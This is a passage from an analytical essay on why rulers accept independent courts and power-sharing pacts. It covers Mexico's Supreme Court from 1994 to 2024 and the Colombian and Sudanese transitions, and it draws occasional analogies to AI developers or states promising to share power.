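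Poland poses a different problem because its court is much older than the 1997 constitution with which it enters the data, at a seat gap of 5 points. In Pasquino and Billi's *The Political Origins of Constitutional Courts* (2009), the Polish judge Lech Garlicki describes how the military government provided for the court in 1982, three months after imposing martial law. Its leaders thought the court would be decorative and harmless. Parliament could overturn the court's rulings on statutes by a two-thirds vote, and the Communist Party controlled more than 90% of the members. Yet the court struck down a government regulation in its first judgment, in 1986, and it survived the fall of communism. Garlicki thinks insurance explains only part of this history, and perhaps not the most important part.

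In the same volume, Pasquale Pasquino suspects that Ginsburg generalised too freely from France. In 1974 President Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party led a coalition, gave minorities in parliament the right to challenge laws before the Constitutional Council. His party could expect to need that right itself before long. Pasquino doubts that most constitutional courts came about this way.

A larger study supports Ginsburg. In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014) used data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011 and found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives adoption, but no general evidence that ideas, federalism or international norms do. Their method allows for lasting differences between countries and for countries' influence on one another.

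Kim and Nolette (2023), in *The Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 172 countries from 1947 to 2019, during which 80 specialised constitutional courts were opened, and estimated what made a country quicker or slower to adopt one. The rate of adoption was 83% lower in common-law countries, where lawyers are used to general courts that hear every kind of case, than in civil-law countries. A recent transition to democracy roughly quadrupled the rate. The largest effect came from the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts who advise governments on behalf of the Council of Europe and tend to favour specialised courts. In years when the Commission was promoting such a court in a country, the rate was about 20 times as high.

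With these influences in the model, the seat gap between parties had no statistically significant effect. When Kim and Nolette dated each court by the constitutional text instead of its first year of operation, a wider gap was actually associated with faster adoption. They also found that the data behind Ginsburg and Versteeg's work wrongly record South Korea as having had a constitutional court continuously since 1948. The data therefore don't count the court created by the 1987 bargain, the best case for the insurance theory, as a new adoption.

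The Venice Commission's effect is probably smaller than it looks. Kim and Nolette count the Commission as active when, for example, it gives an opinion on a draft law to establish a constitutional court, and a government with such a draft is usually well on the way to creating one. The effect remained when they tried to correct for this. They also address a narrower question than Ginsburg and Versteeg do. An ordinary supreme court that can strike down laws can also protect a losing party, but Kim and Nolette's main analysis does not count a country that chooses this option as an adopter. Legal tradition and foreign advice may therefore do more to explain which type of court a country chooses than whether it adopts judicial review. The result that runs opposite to the insurance theory's prediction is harder to reconcile with the theory.

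### Whether more danger brings more independence

Because a court can exist on paper without restraining anyone, Epperly and Zeng study how independent courts are in practice. Their measure of the demand for insurance combines how likely leaders are to lose office with how dangerous losing it would be. They multiply a score from 0 to 1 for the strength of the opposition in the legislature by one plus the share of the country's earlier post-war leaders who suffered prison, exile or death after leaving power. If the opposition scores 0.4, the demand for insurance is 0.4 in a country where none of those leaders were punished and 0.8 in one where all of them were.

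Epperly and Zeng found that higher demand was associated with more independent courts across 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006, after controlling for national income, the age of the democracy and lasting differences between countries. Causation could still run the other way, because jailing former leaders may be easier in a country with weak courts.

To deal with this, Epperly and Zeng used instruments, which are outside influences that should affect the demand for insurance but have no other effect on the courts. Their first instrument multiplied oil production by the fate of former leaders in neighbouring countries. Governments with oil money can spend more without raising taxes and are less likely to lose elections, while the fate of neighbouring leaders may affect how much a leader fears losing office. The second instrument used foreign aid in place of oil. In the model with both instruments,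 moving from the lower to the upper quartile of demand raised judicial independence by one standard deviation, about as much as several Latin American judiciaries changed over their countries' whole democratic experience.

These instruments are plausible, but they may not be valid. Oil money might weaken courts directly by paying for patronage, and a wave of prosecutions might change how judges behave across a region. Epperly and Zeng's statistical check for such problems gave a p-value of 0.08; a value below 0.05 would usually count as a warning. The check would also have trouble detecting a flaw in the measure of neighbouring leaders' fates, because both instruments use that measure.

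A strong opposition is also an uncertain sign of demand for insurance, because a divided legislature may find it hard to attack the courts even if none of its members want insurance. Ginsburg makes this point himself, and Boston and colleagues (2023), in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, develop it into a rival explanation. In their model, an ineffective legislature leaves decisions to judges and is too weak to rein them in, so the courts become independent without anyone having planned it. If this is right, judges are independent because everyone else is weak. A promise to share power would lose this protection as soon as a developer or state gained a decisive lead, because the winner would not be weak.

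### Elites who want to keep getting their way

*The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* (2000), by the legal scholar Ran Hirschl, examines reforms in Canada in 1982, New Zealand in 1990, Israel in 1992 and South Africa in 1993. Hirschl argues that political and economic elites who felt threatened by the growing influence of outsiders moved decisions into the courts to preserve their own dominance. Moure, in a note on Hirschl's later book, describes an interplay between political elites, economic elites and senior judges.

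Hirschl's and Ginsburg's accounts of Israel are more alike than their theories. A secular elite of mainly European Jewish origin had dominated Israeli politics for decades. By 1992 it faced a rising ultra-orthodox party and mass immigration from the former Soviet Union. Secular politicians passed two basic laws that protected civil rights and empowered the Supreme Court to strike down legislation. Ginsburg calls this insurance, but he also says that it protected the elite's values from future attack, which is close to Hirschl's description.

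Whether a limit lasts depends partly on which of the two motives produced it. A limit adopted as insurance protects whichever side loses, so parties that alternate in power each have a reason to keep it. A court that protects one declining group constrains the rising majority year after year and never protects it. The majority's leaders may tolerate the court for a while, but they have little reason to defend it. Others would similarly suspect an AI developer of protecting only itself if it proposed shared institutions just as its lead was shrinking, especially if people who agreed with it would run them.

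### When fear of losing leads to a grab for control

Popova's comparison of Russia and Ukraine is the most direct evidence that fear of losing can make rulers interfere more with courts. Governments did so in both countries, but in Ukraine, where elections were more competitive, those in power put more pressure on the courts and won more often. In *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies*, she also argues that fierce competition gives the government a stake in more court cases, and she tests her argument on disputes over who could register as a candidate for parliament. Her wider project covered 1,000 lower-court decisions from 1998 to 2004 and included defamation suits against the media.

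The party in the earlier court example has an even chance of re-election. If it accepts an independent court, it expects 65 points: half of the 90 it would get by winning, plus half of the 40 it would get by losing. If it takes control of the courts instead, it gets 100 points for winning and nothing for losing. Such a grab is therefore worthwhile if it raises the party's chance of winning above 65%, which keeping a popular opponent off the ballot could easily do.

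Now suppose the leaders risk prison, so that losing without protection is 200 points worse than losing with it. If they are certain that an independent court would protect them, a grab is worthwhile only if it raises their chance of winning above 87%, because a failed grab would be disastrous. The threshold drops to 67% if they think the court has a 50% chance of protecting them, and to 58% if they think it has a 25% chance. Greater danger therefore makes an independent court more attractive to leaders who trust it, but gives leaders who don't another reason to hold on to power.

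This may be how Epperly and Zeng's results fit with Popova's. Their sample consists of democracies, some long established, where leaders have reason to expect that courts will still be independent after they leave office. *The Provision of Insurance?* (Epperly 2013) found that former leaders were significantly more likely to escape punishment in countries with independent courts. Popova's chapter *Judges and Politicians* limits her theory to regimes that are neither consolidated democracies nor consolidated autocracies. A Ukrainian president pressing judges to rule his way could hardly expect the same judges to stand up to his successor.

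Timing also matters. The South Korean factions designed their court before any of them knew who would hold the presidency under the new constitution, and none could fill the court alone. Ukraine's incumbents were already in office and had judges they could influence. Competitors in an AI race would be more like the South Korean factions if they made their promises before any of them could cripple the others.

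### When one side no longer expects to lose

Thailand had the conditions for a strong court when it adopted its 1997 constitution, because several parties were competing for power. The drafters gave the Constitutional Court wide powers, including a role in policing corruption. The balance changed when Thaksin Shinawatra, a billionaire, won the 2001 election. Shortly before, the anti-corruption commission had found that he had filed a false declaration of his assets, but the court accepted that he had not done so deliberately and let him become prime minister. According to Ginsburg, he then used his money and influence to undermine many of the institutions meant to restrain him. The army removed him in a coup in September 2006 and disbanded the court, though it left most of the other watchdogs in place. A new constitution established another court the following year.

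Even successful courts seem to avoid confronting a clear winner. In 2004 South Korea's National Assembly impeached President Roh Moo-hyun, and while the Constitutional Court was considering the case, his party won an absolute majority in a parliamentary election. A month later the court ruled that he had broken the law but that removing him would be disproportionate. In all four Asian cases that Ginsburg (2009) examined in *The Politics of Courts in Democratization*, where judges had to decide whether a prominent politician could take or keep office, the courts appeared to follow the majority. That may be sensible in a democracy, where the majority can change at the next election, but it would offer little reassurance to someone who had lost permanently.

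None of the statistical studies can show how a permanent winner would behave. Ginsburg's regression and the two studies of adoption cover what politicians set up, which is better evidence of why they sign than of whether they comply. Epperly and Zeng come closer to measuring compliance because they track judicial independence year by year, but they cover only democracies, where the government can still lose. In their formula, a ruler who faces no opposition in the legislature has no demand for insurance, however badly the country has treated its former leaders. The historical record also has few real tests of permanence. The KMT looked immovable when it disciplined Taiwan's justices in the 1950s, but it lost the presidency about four decades later.

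## Mexico's Supreme Court, 1994 to the present

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed for 65 years when it gave the Supreme Court the power to strike down laws in December 1994. The party lost the presidency six years later. The court went on restraining presidents from other parties until 2024, when a new governing coalition gained enough power to end the tenure of about 7,000 judges, including the court's own.

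### What the 1994 reform changed

President Ernesto Zedillo sent the reform to Congress within days of taking office, and the government published it on 31 December. Finkel writes in *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* that when the old court found a law unconstitutional, it could protect only the person who had sued, and the law stayed in force for everyone else. The justices served for about ten years on average and often left for better political posts, so they had good reason to please the ruling party.

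Zedillo removed all 26 justices and nominated 11 new ones, who would serve for 15 years instead of for life. The Senate now had to confirm justices by a two-thirds vote, which would normally prevent one party from choosing them alone, but the PRI held 74% of the Senate's seats in 1994. A new Federal Judicial Council took over appointing and disciplining lower-court judges.

The reform also created two ways to have a law or government act struck down for everyone. Public bodies, including states and cities, could ask the court to settle disputes over which of them had authority. A third of a legislature's members could challenge a law it had passed, as could the attorney general.

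Both powers came with limits that suited the PRI. Eight of the 11 justices had to agree before the court could strike anything down. In a dispute over authority, the federal government could have a city's act annulled for everyone, but a city that won against the federal government got relief only for itself. Legislators had 30 days to challenge a new law, so they could not use this route against laws the PRI had passed in earlier decades. They could not challenge electoral laws until a 1996 reform.

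### Was the PRI insuring itself?

Finkel argues that the PRI accepted a stronger court because it was losing control of some states and cities and could no longer count on keeping the presidency. The court might rule against the party while it still governed, but it could also protect the party from opposition governments, first locally and later perhaps nationally. Her main evidence is the official vote in presidential elections:

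| Election | PRI | National Action Party (PAN) | Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD) or its 1988 coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 83.3% | 13.9% | – |
| 1976 | 93.6% | – | – |
| 1982 | 71.0% | 15.7% | – |
| 1988 | 50.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| 1994 | 48.7% | 25.9% | 16.6% |

Amending the constitution takes two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and a majority of the state legislatures. The PRI no longer had two-thirds of the Chamber of Deputies, so Zedillo needed votes from the conservative PAN. He had proposed requiring the support of 45% of a legislature's members to challenge a law, and the PAN got this lowered to 33%. The 45% threshold would have been much less useful to the PAN than to a large party that had just lost its majority, which the PRI might soon become. The PAN also secured the post of attorney general and got the president's appointments to the judicial council cut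 from two to one. The left-wing PRD opposed the reform because it thought the court would still be too weak.

The timing of the reform fits the fear-of-defeat explanation less well. Finkel writes that the PRI first lost its two-thirds majority in 1994, but *Bargaining Among Partners* (Saavedra Herrera 2026) dates the loss to 1988. The PRI also led its nearest rival by more in 1994 (about 23 percentage points) than in 1988 (19 points). If fear of defeat was enough to produce a stronger court, the party might have created one six years earlier.

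Finkel argues that rulers put off this kind of reform until they are close to needing it, because a strong court constrains them as soon as it exists. She adds that the PRI was divided between hardliners, who refused to contemplate giving up power, and Zedillo's network, which accepted that the party might lose. This is plausible, but it means the reform depended on who led the party as well as on its chances of staying in power.

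Other scholars think the PRI was trying to restore confidence in its rule. *Judicial Reform in Mexico* (Inclán Oseguera, 2009) argues that the reformers needed legitimacy because they faced growing competition and a discredited Supreme Court. Domingo (2000) describes increasing pressure on the state to deliver the rule of law, as failures of the justice system frequently made headlines. Zedillo had promised a thorough judicial reform as a candidate in July 1994, which suggests that he was not simply reacting to the election result.

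Foreign pressure seems to have mattered less. The World Bank was encouraging developing countries to reform their courts to reassure investors, but Finkel found that Mexico did not borrow from it for this purpose in the 1990s. The United States gave only small-scale aid. Zedillo also largely ignored a proposal drafted by several justices that would have given the court much broader powers.

The need for legitimacy explains why Zedillo wanted a visible reform, and insurance helps explain its details, especially the 45% threshold. The ban on electoral cases is harder to explain as insurance, since a party that expects to lose should worry about its successors rewriting the electoral rules. In 1994 the PRI apparently still worried more about what the court might do to the party's own electoral rules.

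### The court after the PRI began to lose

The PRI lost its majority in the Chamber of Deputies in 1997. A year later the court used its new powers against the party for the first time. PRI legislators in the state of Quintana Roo had passed an electoral law giving a majority of seats to whichever party came first, because they expected to win with less than 40% of the vote. PRD legislators challenged the law, and all 11 justices voted to strike it down.

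Zedillo lost a case in August 2000. Opposition members of Congress were investigating whether banks had illegally financed PRI candidates in 1994, including Zedillo, and his government had refused to hand over the records. The court unanimously ordered him to release them within 30 days, and his officials complied on time. The PRI had just lost the presidency to the PAN's Vicente Fox, and Finkel concedes that Zedillo may have been too weak to resist.

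The former ruling party, the PRI, soon benefited too. Members of Congress from the PRI and PRD challenged a May 2001 decree by Fox that would have let private companies sell surplus electricity to the state. In April 2002 the court struck it down by eight votes to three, the minimum majority required. This was an example of what Dixon and Ginsburg call policy insurance, since the PRI legislators used the court to defend a state monopoly that their party had long maintained.

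Other politicians also used the court heavily. In his doctoral thesis, *Democracy, judicialisation and the emergence of the Supreme Court as a policy-maker* (2013), Saavedra-Herrera counts 63 cases between 1917 and 1994 of the constitutional kind reserved to the court, and more than 2,000 after the reform took effect in 1995. He attributes the court's new influence to the reform, the division of power among several parties and unusual stability among the justices. The prospect of losing in court could also change policy. Fox cancelled a new airport in Mexico City, for which he had already expropriated land, because the landowners protested and the justices were likely to rule against him.

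### The amendment of September 2024

Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who won the presidency in 2018 with his National Regeneration Movement (Morena), clashed repeatedly with the judges. In 2022 he tried to change the electoral system by amending the constitution. He was popular and had a majority in Congress, but the opposition had enough votes to block the amendment. His allies then passed some of the changes as ordinary law, and the Supreme Court struck them down because the legislators had violated the required procedure.

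That changed after the election of June 2024. Morena and two smaller allies, the Labor Party (PT) and the Green Party (PVEM), ran as a coalition and won a majority of the vote. The constitution allows a party's share of seats in the Chamber of Deputies to exceed its share of the vote by at most eight percentage points. Saavedra Herrera explains that the coalition got around this limit by spreading its winning candidates among the three parties. Each party stayed within the limit, but their combined excess was more than twice the limit. The electoral authorities allowed this, and the coalition received 364 of the 500 seats.

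The governing coalition was three seats short of two-thirds in the Senate. Two senators elected for the PRD defected to it in August, and a PAN senator supplied the last vote the following month. The Vance Center's *Mexico. Judicial System Assessment* (2024) records opposition legislators' complaints of pressure to vote for the reform and a report that another senator stayed away because of threats to imprison his father. The Senate passed the amendment by 86 votes to 41, and within about a day 17 state legislatures had approved it, enough for ratification.

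The amendment replaced appointment with popular election for every judge in the country, in two rounds planned for 2025 and 2027. It reduced the Supreme Court from 11 justices to nine and cut their terms from 15 years to 12. It also abolished the Federal Judicial Council and created a separate tribunal to discipline judges, who could not appeal its decisions. In a discussion published by Judicature International, Driscoll says the reform also aimed to limit the court's ability to suspend laws while reviewing them.

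López Obrador said he wanted to end corruption in the courts and give the public control over them. Polls in June 2024, one of them by Morena, found about 80% of respondents supported the reform, although only half had heard of it before being polled. The coalition therefore had little reason to expect voters to punish it for the reform.

### Why the court could not stop it

The PRI, now a small opposition party, joined the PAN and others in asking the Supreme Court to overturn the amendment. The justices considered a compromise that would have kept elections for the Supreme Court but cancelled them for other federal judges. On 5 November 2024, seven of the 11 justices voted for it, one fewer than the eight needed, so the challenge failed (Ore 2024, *Mexico Supreme Court fails to block some elements of judicial reform*). A PRI president had introduced the eight-vote rule 30 years earlier.

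Three of the four justices who voted against the compromise were widely seen as sympathetic to the government. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico to move forward with judicial elections after Supreme Court stalemate* reports that the fourth, Alberto Pérez Dayán, disliked the reform but thought the court had no authority over a constitutional amendment. Chief Justice Norma Piña then tried and failed to lower the threshold to six votes. Eight justices had submitted their resignations a week earlier, AP reports in *Mexico Supreme Court rejects last-ditch effort to limit judicial overhaul*.

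An eighth vote might not have saved the judges. Congress had amended the constitution again in October to prevent courts from reviewing amendments, and the new president, Claudia Sheinbaum, had indicated that she would ignore a ruling against the 2024 reform. The 1994 reform had given the justices power to strike down laws that conflicted with the constitution, but the coalition could now amend the constitution itself.

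The legal scholar Roberto Gargarella thinks the justices should have been bolder. In his foreword to López-Noriega and Martín-Reyes's *The Judicial Storm* (2025), he argues that courts should usually defer to elected politicians but be very suspicious when those in power rewrite the rules to benefit themselves. Such changes should have broad support across parties and, where possible, take effect only after the politicians who made them have finished their terms. Delay would bring back some of the uncertainty that insurance depends on, because politicians could not be sure of being in power when their new rule applied. But someone would have to enforce the delay against a coalition that could also amend the rule requiring it.

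Saavedra Herrera writes that from 1988 until September 2024, no single political force could amend the constitution without the opposition. The new court operated entirely within that period. The division of power did not create a strong court by itself, since the old one remained weak for six years after 1988. Zedillo's dismissal of all 26 justices shows that an amendment could always remove the judges. But he needed the PAN's votes to do it, and the PAN used them to make the new court stronger. Morena's coalition needed only a few defectors from the established opposition parties.

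The coalition could still lose a later election and want independent judges then. But in the earlier court example, this prospect protected the court only if the governing party had a substantial chance of losing. Morena's leaders had just won a large victory and may have thought their risk was low. Similarly, an AI developer or state might need only a temporary lead to escape a promise to share power, if that lead gave it enough time to rewrite the terms before its rivals recovered.

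### New judges and new vetoes

About 13% of voters took part in the first judicial election, in June 2025. Many followed printed lists of recommended candidates that factions of the governing coalition had handed out. Sheinbaum denied that this pointed to a problem with the reform, but in May 2026 she proposed several changes to it. Congress moved the second election from 2027 to June 2028, set up a commission to standardise the evaluation of candidates, and restored two separate sections of the Supreme Court because a single panel could not handle the workload. Mexico City's legislature voted 46 to 17 on 1 October to move the city's own judicial election to the same month, according to Vanguardia's *Congreso de CDMX aprueba aplazar elección judicial hasta 2028* (2026). None of these changes restored the old appointment system.

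The coalition has had more trouble agreeing on electoral reform. In March 2026, Sheinbaum proposed to cut public funding for parties and change how they win seats through proportional representation. Morena could not reach two-thirds without the PT and PVEM, both of which stood to lose money and seats. Both parties opposed the proposal, and it fell far short of two-thirds, with 259 votes for and 234 against. The PT's leader argued that it would destroy Mexico's party system, according to AS/COA, an organisation that follows politics in the Americas.

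The two allies had helped remove the judges, but they used their veto when their own position was at risk. Sheinbaum plans to resubmit the electoral reform after the 2027 elections, as The Rio Times reports in *Sheinbaum to Retry Mexico Election Overhaul* (2026). Even if Morena won a sweeping victory that year, it would still depend on its allies in the Senate, because senators serve until 2030.

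## Taking turns in office: Colombia and Sudan

A constitutional court protects whoever loses an election. Rivals can also stop competing for office for a time by agreeing who will govern and when. Colombia's two main parties did this in the late 1950s and kept to their timetable for 16 years. In Sudan, the generals and the civilian opposition agreed in 2019 that a soldier would lead the country first and a civilian second, but the generals seized full power shortly before the civilian's turn.

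A timetable for taking turns in office makes the commitment problem clear, because on a known date the side in power must hand over to a rival it may be able to keep out.

### Colombia's National Front

Supporters of the Liberal and Conservative parties had been fighting since the late 1940s in a conflict that Colombians call La Violencia, which killed some 200,000 people. In June 1953 General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla overthrew the Conservative president, Laureano Gómez. Many politicians in both parties welcomed the coup until Rojas showed that he meant to stay in power and build his own movement.

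Gómez, in exile in Spain, met the Liberal leader Alberto Lleras Camargo at Benidorm in July 1956. They agreed to restore constitutional government together and then rule in coalition. A shutdown by businesses, banks and students forced Rojas out in May 1957, and a military junta took over for the transition. The two leaders met again at Sitges that July and agreed that the parties would share power equally for 12 years under terms that voters would write into the constitution.

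About 95% of voters approved the plan in a plebiscite on 1 December 1957. The two parties would split seats in Congress, cabinet positions and other government posts equally, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority for most decisions. Elections continued, but they only decided which faction of each party would fill its half. In the 1958 Senate election, the Liberals won 58% of the vote and the Conservatives 42%, but each party took 40 of the 80 seats. A proportional division would have given the Liberals 46 seats, six more than they received.

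The plebiscite had not said that the presidency would alternate. The parties expected a Conservative to go first, but the Conservatives could not agree on a candidate, and Gómez ended up backing Lleras Camargo, who won easily in May 1958. In 1959, with a Liberal already in office, Congress amended the constitution to make the presidency alternate until 1974. This lengthened the arrangement from three presidential terms to four and gave each party two. The Conservatives therefore got their most valuable promise when they could no longer rely on the Liberals' uncertainty about who would go first, though they did have half of Congress and half the cabinet.

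### Why each president left on time

A Conservative followed Lleras Camargo in 1962, a Liberal took over in 1966 and another Conservative in 1970. Because the parties divided the other posts equally, each gave up much less when it handed over the presidency. Suppose that control of the whole government is worth 100 points a term, 20 for the presidency and 80 for all the other posts. The party with the presidency then has 60 points and the other party has 40. A party that hands over on time still has 40 points in the next term. If a failed attempt to seize everything would leave it with nothing, the attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 40% chance of success. If each president's party took all the posts instead, a party that handed over would have nothing in the next term, so a seizure with almost any chance of success would be worthwhile. The prospect of another turn later makes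 a seizure less attractive in both cases.

Neither party was well placed to seize power anyway. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, points out that small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting in La Violencia, while the national army stayed largely out of it. The parties had no organised armies of their own, so neither had to disarm and hope the other would not attack. Walter also thinks the rigid division of offices reassured both parties, because each knew exactly how much power it would have.

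Both parties also had reason to fear the army. It had removed a president in 1953, and some officers attempted another coup two days before the 1958 election, briefly capturing Lleras Camargo. A party that broke the pact would have risked bringing back a military government that might exclude both parties.

The Conservatives left office in 1974 without the promise of another turn, since the timetable had run out and they faced an open election against a larger party. But a 1968 constitutional amendment had limited what they would lose if defeated. It kept the equal division of executive posts until 1978 and entitled the second-largest party to a fair share after that. The Liberal candidate won in 1974 with 56% of the vote, against 31% for Gómez's son, and the Conservatives still received half the cabinet.

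### The people the pact left out

The Library of Congress's country study of Colombia credits the National Front with gradually reducing confrontation between the parties. But it also reports that, because every policy needed support from both parties, government often stalled, voters lost interest and each party split into quarrelling factions.

No third party could hold seats in its own name. Rojas got around this by founding a movement, the National Popular Alliance (ANAPO), and running its candidates under the Liberal and Conservative labels. By 1966 it was winning about 17% of the Senate vote, almost all of it as a Conservative faction. Only Conservatives could stand in the 1970 presidential election, and Rojas was one of four candidates. He led in the early returns. The government then stopped radio stations from broadcasting partial results, and the official count gave the National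 Front's candidate, Misael Pastrana, 40.7% to Rojas's 39.1%, a margin of 63,557 votes.

Many of Rojas's supporters believed that the government had stolen the election. The government imposed a curfew and put him under house arrest. Some of his followers later helped form a guerrilla group, M-19, named after the date of the vote, 19 April. Two other guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN, had already emerged in the 1960s. The pact gave left-wing movements little prospect of winning power through elections, though these two groups had other grievances too.

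Whatever happened in the count, the pact gave neither party a reason to accept an outsider's victory. Two leading AI developers or states might similarly insure only each other against losing, and might even cooperate to keep a third competitor from catching up.

### Sudan's planned handover

In April 2019, after months of protests, Sudan's army overthrew Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled for three decades. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan took charge of a military council. His deputy, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commanded the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a powerful paramilitary force. On 3 June security forces attacked a protest camp in Khartoum and killed more than 100 people. Huge demonstrations followed. Mediators from the African Union and Ethiopia helped the generals reach an agreement with the main civilian alliance, the Forces of Freedom and Change.

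The constitutional document they signed in August 2019 set out a 39-month transition ending in elections. A Sovereign Council of five soldiers and six civilians, including one civilian acceptable to both sides, would act as head of state. A soldier would chair it for the first 21 months and a civilian for the last 18. A civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, would run the government, but the soldiers on the council would choose the ministers of defence and the interior. Council members could not stand in the elections that followed.

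Under the original timetable, the chair would have passed to a civilian in May 2021. A peace agreement with several rebel groups in October 2020 restarted the 39-month transition, and the generals and civilians then disagreed about the new handover date, which many civilians expected to be in November 2021. On 25 October 2021 al-Burhan dissolved the council and the government, and soldiers detained Hamdok. Al-Burhan said he had acted to prevent a civil war. Two weeks later he appointed a new council with himself as chair.

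### Arms, fear and outside pressure

| | Colombia, 1958–1974 | Sudan, 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the arms | An army that neither party commanded as its own | The generals, who also had the first turn |
| What the outgoing side would keep | Half of Congress, the cabinet and other posts | Seats on the council and command of the troops |
| What it feared | Four years under a rival president, or another military government | Prosecution and the loss of the army's businesses |
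| What outsiders could do | No outside power guaranteed the pact | Mediate, suspend aid and debt relief, and withhold recognition |

Sudan's civilians had to wait unarmed while the people they were supposed to replace controlled the army. Their main source of pressure was mass protest, which had helped win the 2019 agreement. Large crowds marched for civilian rule four days before the coup, but protesters could not stop soldiers from arresting ministers. Walter quotes Robert Mugabe making a similar point in 1977, during the talks over white-ruled Rhodesia. He said he would rather have his own side control the army and leave his opponent every seat in parliament than the reverse.

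The generals also had much more to fear from leaving office than Colombia's presidents did. The constitutional document called for an investigation into the killings of 3 June and for accountability for crimes committed since al-Bashir took power in 1989. Both al-Burhan and Hemedti had commanded forces in Darfur, where the International Criminal Court was investigating atrocities, and Hamdok's cabinet had agreed in August 2021 to hand al-Bashir over to the court. Civilian leaders also wanted control of the army's many companies. Council members had some immunity, but a future legislature could remove it. In Dixon and Ginsburg's terms, the pact offered the generals little personal insurance. A broader amnesty might have made them more willing to leave, but it would have let those responsible for the killings escape justice.

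To include this danger in the arithmetic for Colombia, suppose a successful seizure is still worth 100 points to the outgoing leaders, but handing over on time is now worth −50, because of the risk of prison, and a failed seizure is worth −100. The minimum chance of success that justifies an attempt falls from 40% to 25%. Men who commanded nearly all the armed forces in the capital probably thought their chances were much better than that.

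After the coup, the United States suspended $700 million in aid, the World Bank stopped payments and the African Union suspended Sudan's membership. In November al-Burhan reinstated Hamdok as prime minister but stayed on as chair, and Hamdok resigned in January 2022. A United Nations mission was there to support the transition, but it had no troops to protect the civilian government.

If AI developers or states agreed to take turns controlling the most capable systems, the order of turns would matter less than what the waiting side held in the meantime. A waiting side with comparable systems of its own, or with control over something the other side needed, would be closer to the position of Colombia's Conservatives in 1959 than to that of Sudan's civilians in 2021.

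### Evidence from negotiated peace

Two cases are too few to show how often such pacts work, but larger studies of civil wars offer some guidance. Walter examined 41 wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She argues that combatants often agree on terms but dare not carry them out, because they must disband their forces before they have any reason to trust a new government. An outside guarantor, able and willing to punish whoever breaks the agreement, can protect them during that period. To be believable, the guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the peace, enough force to punish a breach, and a way to show that it will act.

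All six wars with a guarantor ended in settlements that lasted at least five years. Only two of the other 35 did, Colombia's and Yemen's. This contrast is somewhat misleading, because in 24 of the 35 the two sides never seriously negotiated. But the difference is still large among wars with serious negotiations, where six out of six with a guarantor ended in such settlements, compared with two out of 11 without one.

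But outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look promising, which would make guarantees seem more effective than they are. Walter's coding adds to the problem, since she counted massive foreign ground forces as a guarantee if they brought peace. Her five-year test is also fairly short. She counts Sudan's 1972 settlement as a success, which the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie backed with little more than a personal promise. The settlement gave the south its own government and divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. It held for 11 years, until the government in Khartoum dismantled southern self-rule and the war resumed.

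That settlement fits a pattern Walter noticed in the six cases. A weak guarantee was enough where the two sides kept substantial political and military power, while agreements with vague terms needed thousands of foreign troops. Her book *Committing to Peace* (2002) concludes that groups will carry out a settlement when they are guaranteed places in the first government and have outside protection while they disarm. *External Intervention in Civil Wars* (2022), a King's College London thesis, found promised guarantees less effective than deployed forces with a mandate to intervene. Sudan's civilians had neither promised guarantees nor such forces in 2021.

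Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, tracked whether peace lasted after the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They distinguished political, territorial, military and economic power-sharing, and found that peace was more likely to last when an agreement covered more of these. Only one of the 38 agreements included no power-sharing, so the study mostly compares more sharing with less and provides little evidence about what happens with none.

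A promise to share military power also has to be carried out. In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003), Hoddie and Hartzell studied 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 and found that peace was significantly more likely to last when the parties fully implemented the military terms. The causation may partly run in the other direction, because enemies who already trust each other find it easier to merge their forces.

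Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, are more sceptical. They found that the way a war ended largely determined whether a country adopted power-sharing rules, and that the rules did not prevent renewed conflict. If so, power-sharing may sometimes get credit for peace that a military balance would have kept anyway.

### Guaranteed seats or limits on everyone

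Both the National Front and the Sovereign Council reserved places in government for particular groups. Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, call this inclusive power-sharing. They distinguish it from dispersive power-sharing, which gives authority to regional governments, and constraining power-sharing, which uses independent courts, protected rights and similar means to limit whoever governs. They used data on 19 institutions to compare how democracies fared between 1975 and 2015.

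Across all democracies, only constraints made a significant difference. The average chance that a democracy would survive the next five years was 95.1%, and it rose to 97.5% when constraints were one standard deviation stronger, which cuts the risk of breakdown roughly in half. Countries that had emerged from civil war within the previous ten years looked different:

| Type of power-sharing | Change in five-year survival after civil war, moving from a low to a high level |
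|---|---|
| Constraining | +20.9% |
| Inclusive | +8.3% |
| Dispersive | −19.7% |

Low and high here mean the 10th and 90th percentiles. The result for dispersive arrangements seems to conflict with Hartzell and Hoddie's finding that agreements do better with more kinds of sharing, including territorial sharing. Graham and colleagues measure whether democracy survives, while Hartzell and Hoddie measure whether peace does. But Graham and colleagues also cite research in which constraints strongly predicted peace and the other two types of power-sharing generally did not.

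Inclusive arrangements seem to help most when former enemies still fear each other. In one of the study's additional tests, they were associated with a lower chance of survival in countries with no current or recent civil war. Similarly, in Colombia, reserved seats helped end the fighting between the parties, but by 1970 they were mainly protecting those parties from newcomers.

Graham and colleagues also distinguished between kinds of breakdown. Inclusive power-sharing reduced the risk that an elected leader would seize extra power, apparently because rivals inside the government could resist. It gave no significant protection against military coups, whereas constraints reduced that risk. The Sudanese coup fits this pattern, though Sudan was not a democracy in 2019 and so would not have qualified for the sample.

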